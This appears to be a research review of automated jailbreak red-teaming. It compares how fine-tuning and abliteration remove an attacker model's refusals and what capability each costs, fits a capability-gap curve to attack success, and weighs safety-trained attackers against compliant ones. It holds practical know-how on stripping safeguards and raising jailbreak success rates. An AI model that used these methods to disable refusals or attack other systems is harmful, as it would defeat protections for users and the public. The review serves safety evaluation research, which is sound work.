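Panfilov and colleagues report no scores from before they added harmless instructions to the training, so either the harmful or the harmless examples could have lowered the IFEval score. The harmless examples had long answers, and a model that learns to write at length may do worse on a test that checks length and format.

A little evidence points the other way. According to the paper's list of training sets, Llama-3.2-1B was trained only on harmless instructions, and its IFEval score fell by just 2 points. But its score started at 40%, so it had less room to fall than a large Qwen model's, and a 2-point drop could be due to chance.

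The difference between families is also hard to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B lost nothing measurable on IFEval, but Llama-3-8B lost 11 points, so Llama models don't always keep their instruction-following. The large Llama models were also trained more gently than the large Qwen models. Any of these differences could explain why one 70-billion-parameter model kept its instruction-following while another of about the same size lost a quarter of its score.

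### A damaged strong model or an intact weak one

For a researcher choosing an attacker, the damaged model's score matters more in comparison with the available alternatives than with its own earlier score. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B scores 57% on IFEval, while the usual attackers in earlier studies, the original Mixtral and the original Vicuna-13B, score about 51% and 28%. The lead over Mixtral is about the smallest difference that IFEval's 541 prompts can reliably detect, but on MMLU-Pro the fine-tuned Qwen leads Mixtral by 20 points and Vicuna by 35. On these tests, at least, it is clearly a better choice than Vicuna and probably better than Mixtral.

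The smaller fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scores 43% on IFEval, well below the original Mixtral, but slightly higher than Mixtral on MMLU-Pro. Someone who chose between them by MMLU-Pro alone would pick the model that follows instructions less reliably. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen scores 4 points higher on IFEval than the 7-billion-parameter one, so a larger model does not always follow instructions better after fine-tuning.

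The case for fine-tuning is strongest for Llama-3.3-70B, where it addresses a serious problem with almost no loss on these benchmarks. The original model refused most goals when Rahman and colleagues used it as an attacker, and the fine-tuned version still scores 67% on IFEval.

Unmodified Qwen2.5 models almost never refused to write an attack in the self-play experiments, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove. It still lowered the larger models' IFEval scores by 14 to 18 points. A researcher who needs only one attacker should probably try Qwen2.5 as released before modifying it.

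### Small average losses from abliteration

The broadest evidence on abliteration comes from Young's 2026 tests of 42 edited models on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, IFEval and two sets of Python programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each model's average score across the five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A difference of one or two points on a single benchmark could be due to chance.

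Only two of the 210 individual scores moved by more than 8 points. Both were on MBPP, where one edit lowered Gemma-4-31B's score by 8.4 points and another lowered OLMo-2-32B's by 13.2.

None of the 42 edits, therefore, changed IFEval by more than 8 points. Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, so the two methods can be roughly compared on the same models. Fine-tuning lowered their IFEval scores by 18 and 16 points, respectively, while none of Young's nine main edits of these models lowered the score by more than 8. That includes the edits that left only 4% or 5% of harmful requests refused. The small drops are less informative for the edits that left about half refused, since an edit that has little effect on refusals may have little effect on anything else.

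This comparison is the best available evidence that abliteration preserves instruction-following better than fine-tuning does, but it isn't controlled. Young scored IFEval more strictly than Panfilov and colleagues did, and the added instruction data may have caused some of the drop in instruction-following after fine-tuning.

Abliteration can badly damage a model's capabilities. As a control, Young corrected one type of edit for the rescaling described earlier. Refusals on Gemma-4-31B fell by another 20 points, but the model scored 53 points lower than the original on HumanEval, 34 lower on MBPP, and about 10 lower on both IFEval and MMLU-Pro. Testing only on MMLU-Pro would have greatly understated the loss in coding ability.

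Removing more refusals doesn't always reduce capability more, though. The four public abliterated models that refused less than the models Young edited had average scores within a point of the original model's.

Young's 2025 comparison of abliteration tools found larger losses in smaller, older models. The largest loss and the largest gain on GSM8K, a maths test, both came from Yi-1.5-9B. Its score fell 18.8 points, from 70.9% to 52.1%, with a tool that automatically searches for a good edit, but rose 1.5 points, to 72.4%, with a simpler tool that edits the model in one pass. General knowledge and common-sense scores changed by less than 2 points in every case, so maths was by far the most sensitive of the three tests.

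This comparison may overstate the simpler tools' advantage. They may have preserved maths ability partly because they removed fewer refusals, but Young reports the number of remaining refusals only for the tool that searches.

### The last refusals cost the most

Measuring how the losses grow requires editing the same model at several strengths. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on a model for soldiers based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The researchers measured what share of 221 questions written by US Army veterans each version answered. The unedited model answered 3%.

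The table shows four of the 24 edited versions, from the weakest edit to the strongest. Changes in score are relative to the unedited model's score, so a 10% loss would lower a score of 50 to 45. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions.

| Questions answered | Military tasks | General tests | IFEval | GPQA Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
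| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | +4.4% | −3.4% | −13.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | +3.0% | −5.7% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | +5.8% | −11.8% | −17.3% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | +6.8% | −14.6% | −21.8% |

As the answer rate rose by the first 66 points, performance on military tasks dropped by only 2%, but the next 24 points brought a further 12% drop. With the strongest edit, the answer rate fell and the model got even more tasks wrong.

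IFEval scores rose slightly at every strength, whereas they fell in the fine-tuned Qwen models. GSM8K scores hardly changed. FitzGerald and colleagues read answers that a heavily edited model had got wrong and found that its reasoning was as long as before but contained more mistakes. Such mistakes would be easy to miss in an attacker because its messages would still look fluent and well organised.

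FitzGerald and colleagues consider losses of 10% to 30% unacceptable for military use. A jailbreak attacker can more easily tolerate some refusals to limit such losses, because the software can resend a refused request but can't restore a lost skill. If refusals are fairly random, a moderately edited attacker with several attempts per turn may therefore do better than a heavily edited one that never refuses. Goals that the attacker always refuses may justify a stronger edit.

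### Why the usual warning sign fails

People who abliterate models often try to limit the damage by measuring KL divergence on harmless prompts. The usual version compares the probabilities that the original and edited models give to each possible first token of a reply. If the original gives token *i* the probability *P*(*i*) and the edited model gives it *Q*(*i*), the divergence is:

*D* = Σ *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

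Identical probabilities give a divergence of zero. Suppose the original model begins 60% of its replies with one word and 40% with another. If the edit changes those shares to 38% and 62%, the divergence is about 0.10, which is the limit Young set for the 2026 edits.

The two largest capability losses came from edits within this limit. Across 56 edited models, Young found essentially no correlation between first-token divergence and the change in capability (−0.03). Divergence over whole replies was a better predictor, and models that diverged more tended to lose more capability (a correlation of −0.48).

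The first token shows only a small part of what a model does. A maths solution or a jailbreak prompt can run to hundreds of tokens, and a mistake in the middle can ruin it even if the first token is unchanged.

Other results also show that a model with a low divergence on its download page may not make a competent attacker. With the searching tool in Young's 2025 comparison, DeepSeek-7B had a divergence of only 0.04 but lost 4.5 points on GSM8K, while Mistral-7B had a divergence of 0.32 and lost almost nothing. FitzGerald and colleagues tested a public abliterated version of Gemma 3 12B with a divergence of 0.10. It scored an average of 12.3% lower than the original in relative terms, with losses of 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, 18.2% on GSM8K and 8.0% on IFEval.

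### Models that reason before answering

Abliteration may reduce capability more in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) removed refusal directions from four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters while the models were running. All four complied with more harmful requests, but the method worked less reliably than it had on ordinary chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. For comparison, the 18-point IFEval loss in fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B is about 30% of its original score.

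A reasoning model can decide to refuse anywhere in its chain of thought, not just at the start of its reply. In one of the four models, a small difference in the wording of the first sentence could determine whether it refused, while in GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models.

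The loss is probably avoidable. A moderate edit to the military model, a descendant of GPT-OSS-20B, lowered its scores on general tests by only about 2%. FitzGerald and colleagues used an automatic search to decide how strongly to edit each part of the model, which may explain why they did less damage. But the small average losses in Young's 2026 tests may not carry over to a reasoning attacker, because Young switched reasoning off. Such an attacker would plan its attack while reasoning, so damage to its reasoning could be especially harmful to its performance.

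### Which of these losses matter to an attacker?

An attacker has to follow a format, stay in its role, plan over several turns and learn from feedback. The benchmarks discussed here measure format-following reasonably well and the other skills poorly or not at all.

IFEval is the benchmark that comes closest to measuring whether an attacker can keep to a format, although Panfilov and colleagues don't report how many malformed prompts their attackers wrote. An attacker's task is easier because it repeats one format, often with an example in the instructions, while IFEval's requirements vary from prompt to prompt.

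If an attacker wrote malformed prompts as often as it failed IFEval prompts, fine-tuning would raise Qwen2.5-72B's share of malformed prompts from 25% to 43%. If each well-formed attempt had a 5% chance of success, its ASR@25 would then fall from about 62% to 51%. This calculation is pessimistic, so the real loss from formatting is probably smaller.

Programming tests may be a useful extra check, because one wrong symbol can make a program fail, much as a missing bracket or field can make an attacker's message fail. HumanEval also showed the damage to Gemma-4-31B far more clearly than IFEval did.

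None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can stay in the role of an attacker. They are unlikely to reveal a fine-tuned model that answers the harmful question instead of trying to get the target to answer it, because their questions contain no harmful requests. A test with one reply per prompt also can't detect an attacker that starts thanking the target after 15 turns.

The benchmarks cover planning only slightly better. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond require several steps of reasoning, but the problem doesn't change as the model works on it, whereas a target reacts to every message. A drop on these tests is a reason for concern, but a steady score is little evidence of how well an attacker will manage a ten-turn conversation. Young acknowledges that the benchmarks in the 2025 comparison may miss losses in instruction-following and in coherence over long texts.

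Learning from feedback is the largest gap. An attacker has to recognise whether the target refused, partly complied or gave a useless answer, and change its approach accordingly. Good instruction-following does not guarantee this ability. The original Qwen2.5-7B scores about 61% on IFEval, yet Feng and colleagues found that it often stopped after a refusal and kept attacking after the target had complied.

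Knowledge matters too, mainly because an attacker that can't tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one will misjudge whether the attack is working. This is a particular risk when the same model grades the replies during the attack, as it did for Panfilov and colleagues. Losses on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond therefore matter, especially for technical goals. The drop on TruthfulQA, which was the military model's largest, is probably less important because many jailbreak prompts rely on an invented scenario.

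### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here compares the original, fine-tuned and abliterated versions of one model as attackers. Panfilov and colleagues tested their attackers only after fine-tuning. Young, FitzGerald and colleagues, and Yamaguchi and colleagues measured refusals and capability but did not test their edited models as attackers. Any claim about how much attacking skill a model loses with its refusals is therefore inferred from benchmarks.

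Qwen2.5-32B would suit this experiment because the original should seldom refuse to write attacks, so a difference in attack success between the three versions would mostly reflect damage to the model. All three would need the same goals, targets, judge and number of attempts. The researchers should also count malformed prompts and messages that answer the harmful question, since these would show which skill was damaged. Repeating the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, which refuses most goals in its original form, would show whether the jailbreaks gained by removing refusals outnumber those lost through reduced skill.

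## How much does the attacker's capability matter to the number of jailbreaks found?

Replacing a weak attacker with a strong one can multiply the number of jailbreaks found by ten or more. That estimate comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who tested a wide range of attackers with the same goals and number of attempts. Other results suggest that a weak attacker can do far better than expected for its capability if it has good software, training for the task or many attempts.

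### The main experiment

Panfilov and colleagues tested hundreds of attacker-target pairs, using models of different families, sizes and abilities. They used four attack methods in which a language model imitates a human red-teamer. They allowed up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 HarmBench goals and measured capability with MMLU-Pro.

The attackers' refusals were removed first. This matters because a capable model that refuses to attack looks the same as an incapable one.

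Once attackers no longer refused, their average success over all targets rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. Against a given target, success fell sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. Both findings can hold if success against each target follows an S-shaped curve with its steep part at a different point, because the average of many such curves is close to a straight line.

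With 50 goals per pair, an ASR of 34% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the evidence comes from the trend over hundreds of pairs rather than from any one pair's score.

### From benchmark scores to predicted success

Panfilov and colleagues summarise the trend with a curve that uses log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A score of 0.60 has odds of 1.5 and a logit of 0.41. On this scale, going from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as going from 0.50 to 0.68, which makes sense because the first improvement halves the model's errors.

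The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The predicted ASR@25 then follows from:

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*

Panfilov and colleagues fitted this curve to each target separately. The median values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

The parameter *b* gives the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. A logit of −0.79 is a probability of 31%, so an equally capable attacker fails on most goals even with 25 attempts. The parameter *k* determines how quickly the success rate changes with the capability gap. Each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. An attacker would need a score of about 0.70 to reach a 50% success rate against a target that scores 0.60.

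Against the same target, fine-tuned Vicuna-13B has a much larger capability gap to overcome. It scores 0.25, which has a logit of −1.10. Subtracting the target's logit of 0.41 gives a gap of about −1.50. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −3.39, which is a predicted success rate of about 3%. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B scores 0.62, which has a logit of 0.49. Its gap is 0.08, which gives −0.64, or a predicted success rate of about 34%.

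The table applies the median curve to six fine-tuned attackers and three hypothetical targets.

| Attacker (MMLU-Pro score) | Target at 0.60 | Target at 0.75 | Target at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B (0.25) | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (0.40) | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (0.46) | 15% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B (0.56) | 25% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (0.59) | 30% | 11% | 1.9% |
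| Qwen2.5-72B (0.62) | 34% | 14% | 2.3% |

If the curve holds for very capable targets, none of these attackers would be much use against them. Qwen2.5-72B would be expected to succeed on about one of 50 goals against a target at 0.90, and in nearly a third of such tests it would succeed on none. A tester who found no jailbreaks with any attacker in the table would therefore have learned very little about the target.

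The curve also shows how much ASR an attacker would lose if removing its refusals lowered its capability. Fine-tuning lowered MMLU-Pro by 0.4 points on average, which would reduce the ASR of an attacker near 0.60 by less than one point. A 10-point loss, like the one in Young's worst edit of Gemma-4-31B, would take an attacker from 0.60 to 0.50 and reduce its ASR against a target at 0.60 from 31% to 18%.

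That estimate does not include any separate effect of worse instruction-following. The attackers used to fit the curve had already been fine-tuned, so the curve reflects their typical IFEval losses. An attacker with the same MMLU-Pro score but intact instruction-following might therefore do somewhat better than the curve predicts.

### Is it really capability?

For any one target, the target's own score is a constant, so changing it would shift *b* without changing how well the curve fits. Each fitted curve therefore shows how success depends on the attacker, but not why the target resists. The claim that more capable targets are harder to jailbreak has to rest on comparisons between targets, but more capable targets are usually also newer, with more safety training.

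The early Llama models were an exception, resisting more attacks than their modest capability would predict. Similarly, in earlier tests, PAIR nearly always jailbroke Vicuna but seldom jailbroke Llama-2-7B, which is not much more capable. Llama-2's developer had trained it heavily to refuse.

The median curve is likely to mispredict the success rate for a particular target. If the target's true *b* is one unit below the median, an equally capable attacker would succeed on 14% of goals instead of the 31% the curve predicts. If *b* is one unit above the median, the attacker would succeed on 55%.

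The result for attackers is also a correlation. Attackers with high MMLU-Pro scores also tend to be larger and newer, and to follow instructions more reliably. The smallest ones sometimes produced incoherent text after fine-tuning, so some of the lowest scores may reflect that damage. One could test for a causal effect by damaging a single model's capability in controlled steps and using every version as an attacker. FitzGerald and colleagues produced such a series when they edited their military model at 24 strengths, but they did not use the versions as attackers.

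MMLU-Pro may also be measuring the wrong ability. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's social science scores predicted its success better than its STEM scores did. They take this as a reason for developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Jailbreaking plausibly depends on understanding how people, or models trained on people's writing, respond to requests.

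However, the benchmark's setup could produce the same result. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, which handicaps them most on questions that need calculation. Scores as noisy as the chemistry results described earlier will correlate more weakly with any other measure, including success at jailbreaking. Repeating the analysis with reasoning allowed would help show whether the setup explains the result.

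### Weak attackers that did better than predicted

Several attacks succeeded far more often than the curve predicts. With Vicuna as the attacker, Mehrotra and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4o on 78% of goals using PAIR and 94% using TAP. The curve predicts 3% for Vicuna against a target with a capability score of 0.60, and GPT-4o is surely more capable than that. In HarmBench's tests, TAP with Mixtral jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo on 42% of goals, where the curve predicts at most 10%.

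Those tests used different goals, judges and numbers of attempts, all of which can move an ASR by tens of points. The absolute level of the curve therefore applies only to the test that Panfilov and colleagues ran. It is more reasonable to use the curve to compare attackers under the same conditions, though one experiment suggests that even then it can overstate the differences between them.

That experiment is ATTCK-R, the multi-turn attack by Rahman and colleagues. Their smallest attacker, a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded on 65% of goals on average, and the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded on 76%. On the curve, that difference corresponds to a very small gap in capability, such as the one between MMLU-Pro scores of 0.25 and 0.31. The gap between these two models should be much larger, because one has 13 times as many parameters as the other.

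The third attacker had 32 billion parameters. Average success over the eight open-weight targets was 70.6%. If that average weights the three attackers equally, the largest succeeded on about 71% of goals, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model. But the two smaller attackers alone also average about 70.5%, so the 70.6% average may exclude the largest one.

The most likely reason for the small difference is the scaffolding, the software around the attacker. ATTCK-R has the attacker keep a written summary of the conversation's progress, including how cooperative the target seems and which tactics the attacker has tried. It also gives the attacker a library that starts with 12 tactics and grows as attacks succeed. When a conversation fails, the software goes back to the last promising turn and tries a new plan from there. A weak model that would struggle to invent a strategy can pick one from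 the library, and it has up to three conversations of eight turns each to make it work.

Rahman and colleagues measured part of this effect by reimplementing GALA, an earlier multi-turn attack. GALA averaged 60.8% on the same targets, so the additions in ATTCK-R raised the average by about 10 points, roughly as much as the larger attacker did. But GALA is also an elaborate system, and its high-level plans came from GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show how a small attacker would do with simple software.

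The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, may have helped the smallest attacker too. It graded every reply, and the attacker used the grades to plan its next message. The attacker has only 0.6 billion parameters, so this feedback came from a model more than 30 times its size.

Another possible explanation is that judging errors narrowed the difference. False successes raise a weak attacker's success rate more than a strong one's, because the weak attacker has more failures for the judge to misgrade. A run counts as a success if the judge labels any reply a severe violation, and the judge can grade up to 24 replies per goal. If it wrongly gave that label to 2% of safe replies, a target that never broke its rules would appear to fail on 38% of goals. Rahman and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on 279 conversations and estimate that its errors shift the attack success rate by about 2.5 points.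 That estimate would be too low if the errors build up over a run.

ATTCK-R also gives little evidence that capable targets are the hardest to jailbreak. All the targets had a standing prompt with safety rules. The table shows the share of 100 goals from JailbreakBench, another published list, on which the attack succeeded.

| Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
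| Qwen3-8B | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86% |

The smallest models tend to be the most vulnerable, but the most robust target was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-5.5, by far the most capable target, was jailbroken on 61% of goals. If GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on MMLU-Pro and the attacker 0.65, assumptions that favor the attacker, the curve would predict a success rate of about 6%. Judging errors might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

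Training for the task can also make an attacker succeed far more often than the curve predicts. SEMA-Auto's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro, so the curve predicts a 5% success rate within 25 attempts against a target that scores 0.75. After training against Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded on 66% of goals against that model in a single attempt, or 28% under the stricter judge. The training taught it how to attack a particular target, which MMLU-Pro doesn't measure, and very probably didn't make it more knowledgeable.

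### Buying success with more attempts

A tester with a weak attacker can also let it try more often. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth, 2025) found that using more computing power on an attack raised its success rate smoothly, against both undefended and adversarially trained models. In all the models studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained from extra adversarial training, although the paper suggests that larger models might eventually reverse this.

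In the worked example, Vicuna's 3% success rate in 25 attempts implies a chance of about 0.13% per attempt, if attempts are independent and all goals are equally hard. At that rate, Vicuna would need about 320 attempts to match the 34% that Qwen2.5-72B reaches in 25. The real number is probably higher because some goals are harder than others. Extra attempts quickly achieve the easy goals, but they don't help with goals that require an approach the attacker never generates.

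This is often still affordable, since a small model costs much less to run than a large one. But every attempt also needs a reply from the target and a verdict from the judge, which cost the same whichever attacker wrote the prompt.

### Would a better judge help instead?

Panfilov and colleagues also tested whether a more capable judge inside the attack loop would lead to more jailbreaks. With the more capable judge, the software was better at picking the attacker's most promising prompt, but ASR@25 did not rise.

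To see why the first half of that result holds, suppose an attacker makes 25 attempts at each of 100 goals and finds exactly one working prompt for 34 of them and none for the rest. A perfect judge choosing one prompt per goal would succeed on 34% of goals, while random choice would succeed on about 1.4% on average. ASR@25 is 34% in both cases because it counts a goal as won if any attempt succeeded.

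More accurate scores from the judge did not lead to better attempts, which is the more surprising result because the attacker sees those scores. This suggests that these attackers make little use of the feedback, and that most of the benefit of 25 attempts comes from trying different things. Feng and colleagues saw something similar in an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. After a near success, its next message usually drew a reply from the target that was worse for the attacker. A stronger or specially trained attacker might make better use of a good judge.

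This finding gives a tester with a limited budget a reason to spend money on the attacker before the judge inside the loop. The judge that scores the replies at the end still has to be accurate. The finding depends on the software using all its attempts or stopping only at a real success. If the software stops as soon as the judge inside the loop reports a jailbreak, an overly lenient judge will end the attack early and lower ASR@25.

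### How far today's substitutes trail their targets

The capability-gap study first appeared in May 2025 and was revised in February 2026, so its curve describes models from 2025 and earlier. Both attackers and targets have improved since then. The relevant gap for a substitute attacker is now the one between the best open-weight models and the targets that researchers most want to test.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored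 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give a similar or somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, with closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. In computer security the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in that field. A substitute may therefore be weakest, relative to its target, on goals that involve hacking.

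Open-weight models may also look better on public benchmarks than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The figures may be out of date, but the difference is a reason for caution when choosing an attacker by its score on MMLU-Pro, which is public.

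A lag in months doesn't convert directly into a gap on the curve. As a rough illustration, suppose the best open-weight model scored 0.87 on MMLU-Pro and the best closed one 0.89. The curve would predict an ASR@25 of 25% for the open-weight attacker, compared with 31% for an attacker that also scored 0.89. If the open-weight model scored 0.85 instead, the prediction would be 20%. Near the top of the scale, a two-point error in a benchmark score changes the prediction about as much as the lag does, so MMLU-Pro is no longer a good way to compare the strongest models.

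Even so, the calculation suggests that a tester who used the best open-weight model as the substitute would miss only a modest share of jailbreaks. Few researchers use such a model. Mixtral dates from 2023, so it is about three years older than a target released in late 2026. A tester who uses it against that target misses far more jailbreaks than one who uses the best open-weight model available.

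Using an older model has practical advantages. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 15 times as many as Qwen2.5-72B, which makes it expensive to run and more expensive to fine-tune. Someone also has to remove its refusals without damaging the model too much, and Young tested abliteration only on models with at most 32 billion parameters. Raschka's figures cover only public models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An open-weight attacker could therefore be much further behind a model that a developer is testing before release than these figures show.

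The lag also grows while the attacker stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Panfilov and colleagues warn that attackers of fixed capability, including human testers, may become ineffective against future models.

Better open-weight models also increase the risk to systems already in use. On the median curve, an attacker that scores 0.62 jailbreaks a target that scores 0.60 on 34% of goals, and an attacker that scores 0.80 does so on 71%. A robustness score can therefore go out of date as soon as someone releases a better attacker, even if the target hasn't changed.

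## When is a stronger safety-trained attacker the better choice?

A stronger safety-trained attacker is the better choice when the only alternative that complies is much weaker, even if the stronger model refuses most goals. Its advantage shrinks quickly when the alternative is a recent open-weight model that complies. Developers can largely avoid the choice by using helpful-only models, but most outside testers can't.

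### The break-even point

Suppose a strong attacker succeeds on 34% of the goals it attempts and a weak one succeeds on 3% of all goals, as the capability curve predicts for Qwen2.5-72B and Vicuna-13B against a target that scores 0.60. If the strong attacker attempts a share *c* of the goals, it wins 0.34*c* of the full list. The two attackers are level when:

*c* = 0.03 / 0.34 ≈ 9%

A strong attacker that refuses nine goals in ten would therefore still find slightly more jailbreaks than Vicuna. The table shows the same calculation for other willing attackers, using their predicted success rates against the same target.

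| Willing alternative | Its success rate | Share of goals the strong attacker must attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 3% | 9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 44% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 25% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 30% | 88% |

The original Llama-3.3-70B completed attacks on only 16% to 21% of goals. A strong attacker that refused as often would rank above Vicuna but below every other entry in the table.

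A tester can also use both models, giving Mixtral the goals that the strong attacker refuses. If the strong attacker attempts 17 of 100 goals, it succeeds on about 6 of them. Mixtral would succeed on about 8 of the other 83, for a total of 14, compared with 10 for Mixtral alone.

### Refusals that are not random, and attacks that are weak

The 34% estimate comes from attackers whose refusals Panfilov and colleagues had removed, so it covers both mild and severe goals. An attacker that still refuses some requests will probably attempt the milder goals, on which the target is also easier to jailbreak. Suppose the strong attacker would succeed on 60% of mild goals and 8% of severe ones, which averages 34% if the goals are evenly split. If all its attempts are on mild goals, it needs to attempt only five of the 100 goals to match Vicuna's three successes.

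Clustered refusals therefore make the break-even point easier to reach, but the higher score gives no information about the severe goals. Even a weak attacker provides more evidence about those goals than one that refuses them all. Testers should calculate the break-even point separately for each category of harm.

The quality of the completed attacks has the opposite effect. Rahman and colleagues found that the few attacks Llama-3.3-70B completed were mostly weak. An attacker that attempts 17% of goals has to succeed on about 18% of those attempts to match Vicuna, so its success rate could fall by nearly half from the assumed 34% before Vicuna overtook it. To match Mixtral, it would have to succeed on 59% of its attempts.

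To replace these assumptions with data, Rahman and colleagues propose varying the attacker and measuring both its completion rate and its attack success rate. They leave this experiment to future work.

### What capable safety-trained models can do

Strong commercial models can be very good attackers once they comply. Kritz and colleagues got several of them to comply, then ran them on HarmBench's 200 standard text goals. Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded on 97.5% of the goals against GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 did best against Sonnet 3.5, a more robust target, succeeding on 60.5%.

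The attackers had many attempts to reach those scores. Each attacker first chose its own strategy and had up to ten rounds to succeed with it. If it failed, Kritz and colleagues gave it eight strategies written by experienced human red-teamers, one after another, with up to ten rounds for each. That allows up to 90 rounds per goal, and each round is a whole conversation. The capability-gap study allowed 25 attempts. The human strategies helped more against Sonnet 3.5 than against GPT-4o, so 60.5% overstates what o3 can do unaided. o3 was also the final judge of all attacks, even its own, although it used a separate judging prompt that no attacker saw.

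None of the attackers produced a useful attack on GPT-4o in the first round, before seeing the target's replies. Reasoning models then improved faster than the others, whereas the weaker attackers in the capability-gap study seemed to make little use of feedback. A test that allows only one or two attempts may therefore miss much of a strong attacker's advantage.

Cooperation was still unreliable. The June 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5 kept reverting to refusals, although the October version cooperated. DeepSeek-R1 refused because it misinterpreted its role as carrying out the harmful request itself. Yet when Hagendorff and colleagues tested four attackers, DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful, scoring 90%. A model's refusal under one set of instructions is evidently a poor predictor of its behavior under another.

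Hagendorff and colleagues' 90% score counts a request as successful if any of nine targets gave a reply with the maximum harm score. The paper's overall figure of 97.14% also pools all four attackers, so it means 68 of 70 requests succeeded in at least one of 36 attacker-target pairings. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the four attackers together succeeded on only two of the 70. The attackers did make a large difference, since no target gave a maximum-harm reply more than about 4% of the time when the requests were sent directly.

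A more recent example involves prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the target reads while working. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compare the attacker of that name, which OpenAI trained for prompt injection, with GPT-5.5, an ordinary production model. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it had to write an attack without testing it on the target, and much better when it could test. On ten data-theft tasks, it matched GPT-Red on the easier ones and then stopped making progress.

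GPT-5.5 was clearly willing and competent at this prompt injection task. It might refuse more often as a jailbreak attacker, because jailbreaks often ask for dangerous information and a prompt injection doesn't have to.

None of these experiments included an uncensored or abliterated attacker under the same conditions. They show that safety-trained models can attack well, but not how much better those models are than a good substitute.

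### Off-the-shelf attackers without special preparation

The best controlled comparison favours the more willing model. *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) tested four unmodified models at IBM. Each model attacked itself and the other three in five-turn conversations on 100 harmful questions. A judge scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the table shows the average of each conversation's highest score.

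| Attacker | Average harm score over four targets |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.84 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.49 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.39 |

Mixtral, the least safety-trained of the four, was the best attacker against every target. But it was also one of the best open models of its time, so this result doesn't show whether a weaker model that complies would beat a stronger one that tends to refuse. The scores also don't show whether an attacker did poorly because it refused or because it lacked skill.

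Kour and colleagues report that models that were easier to jailbreak tended to be better attackers, with a rank correlation of 0.67. With only four models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six. The relationship is plausible for models of similar capability, since light safety training would make a model both easier to jailbreak and a better attacker. It is unlikely to hold across generations, because newer models can be both harder to jailbreak and better at attacking.

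Researchers still use safety-trained attackers. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to test whether their training method made reasoning models safer. GPT-4o ran Crescendo, the gradually escalating attack, for up to eight turns on each of ten tasks. It succeeded on six tasks against a 32-billion-parameter model before this training and on two after it.

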